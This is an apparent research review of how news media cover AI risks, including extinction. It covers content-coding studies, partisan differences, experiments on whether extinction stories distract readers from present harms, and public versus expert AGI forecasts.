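To find out whether the rules are clear, researchers have several coders label the same texts and compare the results. The percentage of texts on which coders agree can be misleading, especially for rare subjects. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks five as mentioning extinction, but only two articles are on both lists. They disagree about six articles and so agree on 94%, even though they mostly picked different articles. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected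 by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Chance would make these two coders disagree on about 9.5% of the articles, and they disagree on 6%, so alpha is only about 0.37. Vicsek's coders generally scored above 0.80, which is good. But a high score shows only that the coders read the rules in the same way, and the rules may still be bad.

Reading 40,000 articles by hand is impractical, so larger studies use a language model to classify them. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first picked out the articles that described some effect of AI. It then summarized each harm in one sentence, which produced 47,731 sentences, and put each sentence into a category. As a check, two of the researchers had already sorted 1,060 of the sentences by hand and put 38 under existential risk. GPT-4o put 36 of those in the same category, but it also put about 12 other sentences there, so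 roughly a quarter of its "existential" labels were wrong. It did far worse with sentences that described no real harm, identifying about five of the 97 that the researchers had found. The study's total number of harms is therefore somewhat too high.

The researchers' printed instructions for GPT-4o also mistakenly define existential threats as risks of unequal access to AI, in nearly the same words as the entry for ethical impacts. If GPT-4o did receive this definition, it must have relied on the category's name instead, since it found almost every sentence that people had labeled existential. The mistake may exist only in the printed version. The result is usable in either case because it was checked by hand.

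Researchers can also start without a codebook. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find groups of words with related meanings in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. They named each group after reading the texts most typical of it. This method can find subjects that nobody thought to look for, but the names depend on judgment, and another team might choose different ones.

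### The years before ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) review the older studies in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* and report that coverage of AI began to grow quickly between 2014 and 2016, and that most studies judged it positive overall. These include Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of the New York Times, the Reuters Institute's 2018 study of the British press, and a 2019 study of American newspapers by Chuan and colleagues. Coverage of business, healthcare and education tended to be favorable, while the worries were about bias, lost jobs, loss of control, and catastrophes such as war. Fast and Horvitz found that fear of losing control of AI was growing in the Times, alongside hopes for medicine, years before ChatGPT was released.

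The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them used the same newspaper. Ryazanov and colleagues note that the New York Times was the main data source in several of the most comprehensive studies. If five teams study the Times and all find its coverage hopeful, we still learn little about the coverage most people read.

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study, found that companies had a great deal of influence on what British reporters wrote about AI. Some critics thought this led reporters to play down the risks. Vicsek and colleagues looked for industry-led hype in 2021 and 2022 and found little. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints about broken ones, and the complaints were more common than the promises. One Times article, for example, called IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted with enormous ambitions,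 a lesson in hubris. Over half of the 208 articles mentioned something AI could not do well, and only five mentioned the fear of mass unemployment.

The same articles, from three leading American newspapers, almost never mentioned AGI or superintelligence, and those that did usually criticized the idea as unrealistic. This supports Hashim's complaint, at least for that year, just before AI became one of the biggest stories in the world. The reporters could reasonably reply that they were covering the products that existed. Nine articles in ten were mainly about the present, and in an earlier study AI experts had asked for more stories about ordinary AI and fewer about superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues suspect that reading many such stories leads people to expect little change, which is plausible, but they didn't question any readers.

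### How much coverage concerns extinction

The best available figure comes from the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers January 2022 to October 2024. Existential risk, defined as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilization because of AI, appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported some harm from AI.

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles that report a harm |
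|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, deception, politics) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech, violence) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article can report several harms. The table leaves out half of the study's twelve categories, including malfunctions and false information, because GPT-4o was too unreliable at recognizing them. Existential risk ranks fifth of the six categories shown, and ninth of all twelve if we count individual harms instead of articles.

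A journalist could correctly report this result as "one in fourteen" of the AI articles that reported a harm or "one in thirty-six" of all AI articles. The 7.24% amounts to about 1,180 articles, which is 2.8% of the 42,853 AI articles in the sample, because most reported no harm. Existential risks are 3.5% of the individual harms, or about 2.7% after adjusting for GPT-4o's errors in the hand-checked sentences. The adjustment is rough because it depends on 38 examples. Counting only the articles the researchers could download, each outlet published on average one article mentioning existential risk every four or five months.

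Coverage varied somewhat by region. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of harm-reporting articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and African outlets mentioned it least. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focuses more on harms people can already see than on public figures' warnings about superintelligence. About seven times as many articles reported societal risks as existential ones, so extinction did not dominate the news. Article counts can't show whether talk of extinction still crowded out some coverage of present harms, as some complain.

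People who remember a panic may still be right, because the study pools nearly three years of coverage and doesn't break the existential share down by month. A burst of alarm in the spring of 2023, when the open letter and the statement on extinction came out, could disappear in the average. The study also counts a front-page interview with a scientist who fears the end of humanity the same as a story about chatbots in schools with one gloomy sentence near the end.

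The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, seems to disagree with Vicsek and colleagues, who found the threat to humanity in only a few articles. It examined the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme in all three. Both studies include the New York Times, but the later one covers the first ten months of ChatGPT, which probably explains a good deal of the difference. The method matters too, because Magalhães and Smit looked for themes that recur across newspapers, and readers can notice a recurring theme even if it appears in only a small minority of articles.

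The same team's second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers six countries and uses different categories. It counts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appears in 20.0% of the American articles. That category also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so 20% is not the share of news about AI catastrophe. Quoting it as that share would roughly triple the first study's figure solely because the categories changed.

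None of these studies was designed to measure coverage of AGI itself. *Expecting AGI*, a paper by Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex accepted for the 2026 conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology, aims to do this for national newspapers in the United States. It sets out to record what newspapers have led readers to expect from AGI, how often each expectation appears, how this has changed, and what makes the claims seem credible. Readers can't try AGI themselves, so they depend on newspaper accounts more than they would for an ordinary product. The abstract says newspapers present AGI as urgent and inevitable, but it gives no sample size or counts. This portrayal is far from what Vicsek and colleagues found in 2021 and 2022, and we will need dated counts to see how far the coverage moved.

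### Whom reporters quote

Three quarters of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied cite somebody from a company. Nearly two thirds cite an expert outside business, such as a university researcher. Politicians and officials appear in 17% and former company employees in 15%. Activists appear in eight articles, or 4%.

The study then compared articles by whether the people they cited had a stake in the product under discussion. A professor describing her own invention has such a stake even though she works for a university. When everyone cited had a stake, 71% of the articles stressed benefits. The figure fell to 46% when the reporter also cited someone without a stake, and to 12% among articles that cited no one with a stake. This suggests that citing an academic is a poor guarantee of independence.

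A story's subject, however, could explain both its sources and its tone. A reporter writing about a new product will call the company that makes it, and one writing about a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. To separate the effect of the sources from that of the subject, researchers would need to compare stories about the same event that cite different people.

Reporters can also challenge claims without citing a second source. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still gave more weight to costs, because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. These percentages are rough, since there were only 52 such articles across the three papers, but they fit Marcus's praise for the Times's news reporters. The grandest promises usually took up only a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry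 who was developing the product.

Older studies found that a small group of people dominated the coverage. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, researchers who examined 30 years of British and American coverage found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. Only 6% of the experts were women, and academics got less attention than experts from industry. A few reporters also wrote much of the coverage. In a sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, the reporter Cade Metz wrote more than 200. If a few reporters rely on a few scientists, readers may see the same opinion in many places and mistake it for a consensus.

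Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT came out, sentences about AI on popular news sites referred even more often to chief executives, lawmakers and heads of government. Reported statements also became more common, but part of that increase came from reports of ChatGPT's output.

Magalhães thinks journalists should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance to the way companies are introducing AI. He accepts that the press has not systematically hyped the technology, but he says reporters serve the interests of Big Tech when they present it as inevitable. Only eight articles included an activist, which supports his premise that such voices were rare. How much room they deserve is a political judgment that counting sources can't settle.

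The complaint about company forecasts remains untested. Vicsek's team recorded who spoke and how favorable each story was, but none of these researchers looked at how reporters handle companies' predictions about AGI.

### Whether the tone has darkened

Ryazanov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of news before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after, drawn from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Monthly articles rose from an average of 132 to 842.

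They then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the software marks a warning, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The researchers chose the labels related to danger, including weapons, crime and deception. At least one of these labels appeared in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% afterward.

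Part of that increase may have occurred because the average article mentioned AI more often, 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, and so had more chances to contain at least one sentence labelled as danger. A fairer measure is the share of danger among all the labels the software assigned, which also rose, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Warnings became three times as common. The change was real but moderate, and most of what people wrote about AI still had nothing to do with danger.

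AI's role in the sentences about danger changed more sharply. Two annotators each read 400 of these sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. The proportion in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% for one annotator and from 31% to 67.5% for the other. In the rest, AI was protecting people from something, or the risk was unclear or balanced by benefits. The annotators agreed on more than 75% of their labels, which is not especially high for three categories, but both found that the proportion roughly doubled.

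Much of the new alarm was about ordinary misuse of chatbots, such as writing fraudulent emails and cheating on exams. Vague warnings, which mentioned "AI risks" without saying what they were, also rose from about 15% of sentences about danger to about 29%. These are arguably worse journalism than a clear warning about extinction, because readers can't evaluate a danger without knowing what it is.

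The articles from before and after ChatGPT come from different mixes of news sites, which weakens the comparison. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT, and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold. If Fox or the Indian sites write about AI more negatively than the BBC does, the average tone would become more negative even if no site had changed its own. Comparing each site with itself would remove this problem and could be done with the existing data, though there are very few early Fox articles to compare.

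Other studies of this period have mixed findings. Vicsek and colleagues cite a study of British headlines that found more concern after ChatGPT, and a preprint that found positive coverage still dominated. Both can be right, because the same article can discuss benefits and costs, as at least half of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' own sample did. If reporters add warnings but keep describing the benefits, one study can find more concern while another finds that coverage is still mostly favorable.

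The tone of free news sites therefore probably became more negative in the first half of 2023, mainly because of misuse and vague fears. None of these counts of risk or tone extends beyond October 2024, so they don't measure coverage from the past two years.

### Left- and right-leaning outlets

The AI dangers that an American reader sees in the news depend partly on the outlet's politics. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 American articles by the publisher's political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse by malicious people was the leading risk in right-leaning outlets, where it appeared in 43.1% of articles, compared with 36.2% in left-leaning outlets. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the leading risk in left-leaning outlets, where it appeared in 36.7% of articles, compared with 25.7% in right-leaning outlets.

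Articles given the same label are often about opposite concerns. Discrimination came up in 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots that favor leftist views, or Google's Gemini drawing the American founders as people of color. Stories in left-leaning outlets were about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, or a pregnant woman whom police arrested because a facial recognition system had picked her out as a carjacker.

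Coverage of AI safety was similarly split. Left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that work badly, such as a chatbot with flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that might work too well and cause catastrophe or human extinction. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning articles and 6.8% of left-leaning ones. This result is not independent confirmation, because the same researchers drew both studies' samples from the same news database over the same period. Right-leaning publishers supplied only about 6% of the American articles in the six-country study. In Australia and New Zealand, the 27-country study found existential risk in 23.1% of right-leaning articles, but the percentages reported for that group are consistent with a sample of just 13 articles, three of which mentioned the risk.

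The two studies appear to contradict each other, mostly because their codebooks categorize risks differently. Right-leaning outlets in North America ranked highest on "societal" risks in the first study, but right-leaning American outlets ranked last on "socioeconomic and environmental" risks in the second. The first codebook puts deception and political manipulation under societal risks, while the second puts them under misuse, where right-leaning outlets ranked highest.

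The Reuters Institute found in 2018 that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security in their coverage of AI, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A later study of British headlines about ChatGPT found no strong polarization, although headlines have little room to show political differences.

### What the counts leave out

None of these counts shows whether the reporting was accurate. An article saying that scientists expect AI to kill everyone by 2030 would count as one article on existential risk. So would an article that gives a survey's median estimate, names the event and the deadline, and explains that respondents disagree widely. A rise in the count could therefore come from more misleading articles or more accurate ones.

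Coders could check accuracy by comparing each claim about expert opinion with the surveys available at the time. This would be slow, but Vicsek's team answered 40 questions about each of 208 articles, and a sample of that size would be enough to show whether serious errors are common or rare.

The counts also mostly cover newspapers and news websites. Anthis and colleagues are the exception in this group. They collected 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts between January 2018 and April 2023, when their access to new posts ended. They combined these with newspaper articles and 57 interviews with people who work in AI, and identified three lasting arguments: whether AI is designed by people or emerges from enormous computing power, whether it is a tool or more like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. The third argument includes much of the debate about AGI risk.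 However, verified accounts belonged to an unrepresentative minority, and the posts stop before the May 2023 statement on extinction.

None of these researchers has coded podcasts or video, which leaves out shows like the one Marcus criticizes and the one Shapira hosts. Listeners to such shows may hear more about AGI in an hour than a newspaper reader does in a month. Transcripts would make the shows easy to search.

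## Experiments on how risk stories change what readers think

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction usually assume that stories about it make readers care less about present harms, such as bias, fraud and job loss, than they otherwise would. Counts of articles can't show whether this is true. Concern about both could rise together as AI becomes more prominent, and the claim could still be true if concern about present harms would have risen even more without the talk of extinction. To test it, researchers have to compare people who read about extinction with similar people who didn't.

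Researchers can test whether risk stories change readers' views by deciding at random who reads what. They can't do the same with a newspaper's coverage, a foundation's spending or a legislature's agenda, which are what many critics of extinction warnings worry about. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out the critics' argument in two steps. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. Either step could be wrong. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the rush to build more AI may then have made people worry about extinction. More money for AI also needn't stop anyone from dealing with its harms.

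### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the largest test of the claim on readers. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

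Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read five about present dangers such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

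Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third they asked all three questions.

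The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
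| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four P values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone, so the researchers adjusted all the P values upward.

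The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on ratings of present harms were also positive, though most were too small to distinguish from zero. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, when participants rated how much present harms would matter. The drop was clearly significant before adjustment and just misses the threshold after it. The adjustment deserves some suspicion here, because it is meant to stop researchers from reporting effects that don't exist. Hoes and Gilardi were reporting that there was no effect, and a stricter threshold makes that case easier to support.

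The better reason to discount the drop is that the third experiment found a small rise. That experiment was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way on the ten-point scale, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its result. A simple average of the two experiments gives a drop of about 0.15 points, which would be a very small distraction, if it exists at all.

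In all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could include human extinction. The scale stopped at ten, which may have left too little room to show the difference.

Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is a fair summary and a weaker claim than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, said when the article came out that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

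### What five headlines can't show

Real readers see far more than five headlines, spread over months. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so the extra worry about extinction may have faded by the next day. They also could not have detected a distraction that builds up slowly. Someone who reads about extinction every week for a year might lose interest in biased hiring software, even though one sitting has no effect.

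The comparison with a control group that read nothing also misses one way that stories about extinction could distract readers. When an editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about wrongful arrests, readers lose whatever concern the story about arrests would have produced. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would match the editor's choice more closely. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could make this comparison without recruiting anyone.

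Ratings also let people report high concern about every risk. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a government with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Rankings would come closer to that choice. The first two experiments included a ranking, along with questions about a petition for responsible AI, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

### Longer texts and a live talk

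Longer texts also changed readers' minds in an American experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and asked them questions before and after reading. They excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, so we know that the people they counted had read the text.

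The readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factors for these changes were about 147,000 and 37, respectively, meaning the results were that many times as probable if views had changed as if they had not. Beliefs about whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the topic most closely related to extinction.

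Some of the change in views on safety testing may come from the questions themselves. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times. The reading packet also mixed catastrophic risks with other harms, so the study can't isolate the effect of reading about extinction.

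Most of the 815 participants were in a different part of the experiment, which is relevant to Weiss-Blatt's advice that reporters avoid attributing human motives to AI. They read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored the wording having no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. Such phrases don't seem to have an immediate effect on readers' opinions, though reporters may have other good reasons to avoid them.

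A live event can also change people's views, especially if they are new to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

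The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates how much opinion shifted, because people chose from seven ranges and the median jumped when a few of them moved from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

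The study had no control group, though little else could have changed the audience's minds within an hour or so. A bigger problem is that people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he hopes for out of politeness, even anonymously. Soares was also one of the two researchers. An audience that starts at 50% is also very different from the general public.

The weakest design is to ask people whether a text changed their minds, because people are poor judges of how much they have changed and can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. Wilson used this design in a pilot whose participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more in favor of federal regulation.

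### From worry to action

Someone may come to think extinction is more likely without ranking it above other problems, supporting a law or doing anything about it. Campaigners who warn about extinction need people to take these further steps, and the evidence on whether people do is less encouraging.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilize the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they want campaigns to talk about jobs and children instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs scored highest and children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but came fourth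 among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show whether all of them, or none, would lead people to protest. The results for jobs illustrate the problem. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. A single line about an AI therapist who made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero, about the middle of the scale. Three different extinction messages might have scored higher, though probably not high enough to beat jobs.

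Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a randomized, preregistered trial in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

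If the index sets the strongest message at 100, a score of 14 doesn't mean that the extinction message moved one-seventh as many people, and the differences between messages could be small in absolute terms. The petition figure covers all participants together, so it shows that many of them would sign something but not which text persuaded them. Signatures broken down by group would be much better evidence than the index. Social Change Lab warned in its funding proposal for the research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside one.

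The forum post finds the same pattern in real protests. It reports that about 300 people attended the largest demonstration yet by the campaign group PauseAI, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less time than going to a march. The petitioners also had a single project that they could stop, and they succeeded.

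Still, the two message tests used different methods in different countries, and extinction ranked near the bottom in both. These results are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, whose readers took extinction more seriously after reading about it, because people can believe a warning without acting on it.

There is hardly any good evidence on whether risk stories change support for policy. At the Harvard talk, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it started so high that it had almost no room to rise.

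### Why extinction might not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and cling to their existing views when reminded of it. They pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They also have *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. If a quantity doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as large after two years. Someone who assumes it will keep growing by the same amount as in the first four months will expect it to be only seven times as large.

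Growth bias could explain why many people think AGI is far away, if AI's abilities really do grow exponentially, which is disputed. It does much less to explain how people judge the stakes, because someone who underestimates the speed of AI progress may still be terrified of the outcome.

The avoidance-of-death explanation fits the experiments poorly. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines increased readers' belief in the risk. If readers dismissed warnings that frightened them, the headlines should have had no effect or the opposite one. Nuclear war is also a deadly subject, yet Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count the 1983 television film *The Day After* as a success in rousing the public. They reply that viewers already knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That reply is an argument for personal connection, which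 seems the most plausible of the three explanations. They admit that they borrowed all three from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Paradox of Doom* that inaction on extinction risk could be rational. In their model, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be around for any future benefit. If the risk is 1% a year, there is about a 60% chance that anyone will be alive in 50 years to enjoy what we pay for today. At 5% a year, the chance drops to about 8%. They conclude that a greater threat leaves people with less reason to invest in avoiding it. But spending on prevention also lowers the risk, so the strength of the effect presumably depends on how much safety the money would buy.

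Their model describes incentives and doesn't show how people behave. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports a survey of 2,147 people in the United States and China about human extinction from any cause, and most of the answers were contrary to what the model suggests. Respondents want society to spend far more on preventing extinction, even though the median American puts the chance of it this century at only 5%.

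### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Institutions are less able than readers to attend to several issues at once. A newspaper with one AI reporter, for example, can't cover two stories on the same afternoon. The distraction claim could therefore be true for editors, foundations or governments even if it is false for readers, but no experiment has tested this. The available evidence comes from observing what institutions did after the warnings of spring 2023.

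Governments continued to address present harms. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November focused more on catastrophe. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential danger, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

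Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also higher after the warnings than in the months just before.

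These figures rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but not a smaller distraction. ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, and nobody knows how much more money or attention present harms would have received without the open letter and the statement on extinction. Foundations may take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 grants may have been decided before the warnings. The figures also stop in 2023, before most of the laws and budgets that critics care about.

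Some researchers still think the distraction is real in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it doesn't settle whether agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention are affected.

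Researchers could test without an experiment whether warnings about extinction crowd out news coverage of present harms, such as biased software and deepfakes. Major warnings often arrive on dates unrelated to news about those harms. If crowding out occurs, stories about present harms should be scarcer in the weeks after a warning than in similar weeks without one. Transcripts of legislative hearings would allow the same comparison for politicians.

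## Surveys of when the public and experts expect AGI

In 2018, Americans expected human-level AI decades earlier than AI researchers did. In surveys since 2025, experts have expected faster progress than the public on most questions. If hype were shaping public opinion, the public should expect AGI sooner than experts do, so the newer surveys weaken the complaint about hype and give some support to Hashim's complaint that journalists dismiss AGI. But the older and newer surveys asked different people different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

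### When the public was ahead of the experts

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results the next year. They asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, they defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". The median respondent put the chance at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

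Zhang and Dafoe calculated from these answers that Americans saw a 50% chance by 2026. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They didn't ask about 2026, but the date fits well with a 54% chance by 2028.

The definition makes no exception for physical work, so machines would have to beat the median cook, nurse and roofer as well as the median programmer. No machine meets it as of 2026, but that alone doesn't discredit a 50% forecast.

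AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2061, 35 years later than the public's date of 2026. In an earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, experts had put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. A 2018 study by Toby Walsh also found a gap between AI experts and non-experts. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2061 and the median non-expert by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

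A technical education made little difference to the near-term forecasts. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50% by 2028, close to everyone else's 54%. They were more doubtful about the long run, giving a median of 73% by 2068 compared with 88% for everyone else.

### Experts now expect faster progress

The clearest recent comparison comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three waves, in which 339 experts and a sample of the American public answered the same questions. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the experts expected AI to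 score 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts.

Expert and public expectations still overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert would expect faster progress in about 58% of such pairs, so many Americans expect faster AI progress than many experts do.

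The public's forecast was much later than the experts' on one question in wave 8, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research group METR. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

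The public's short-term forecast was much closer to the experts'. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median member of the public expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 3.4 for experts. Together, the public's two medians imply that the length would double in about eight months and then take more than ten years to grow less than threefold. The medians may come from different people, but the pattern suggests many respondents chose a year that felt distant instead of extending the recent trend.

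None of these forecasts is about when AGI will arrive. The institute's summary of wave 8 gives AGI dates for the experts and superforecasters but not for the public. So LEAP is evidence that Americans expect slower AI progress than experts do, but only indirect evidence that they expect AGI later.

### What Swedes expect

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) write in *When Will AI Transform Society?* that researchers have paid little attention to when ordinary people expect AI to change society. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. The survey's closest equivalent to AGI was computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would lead to this.

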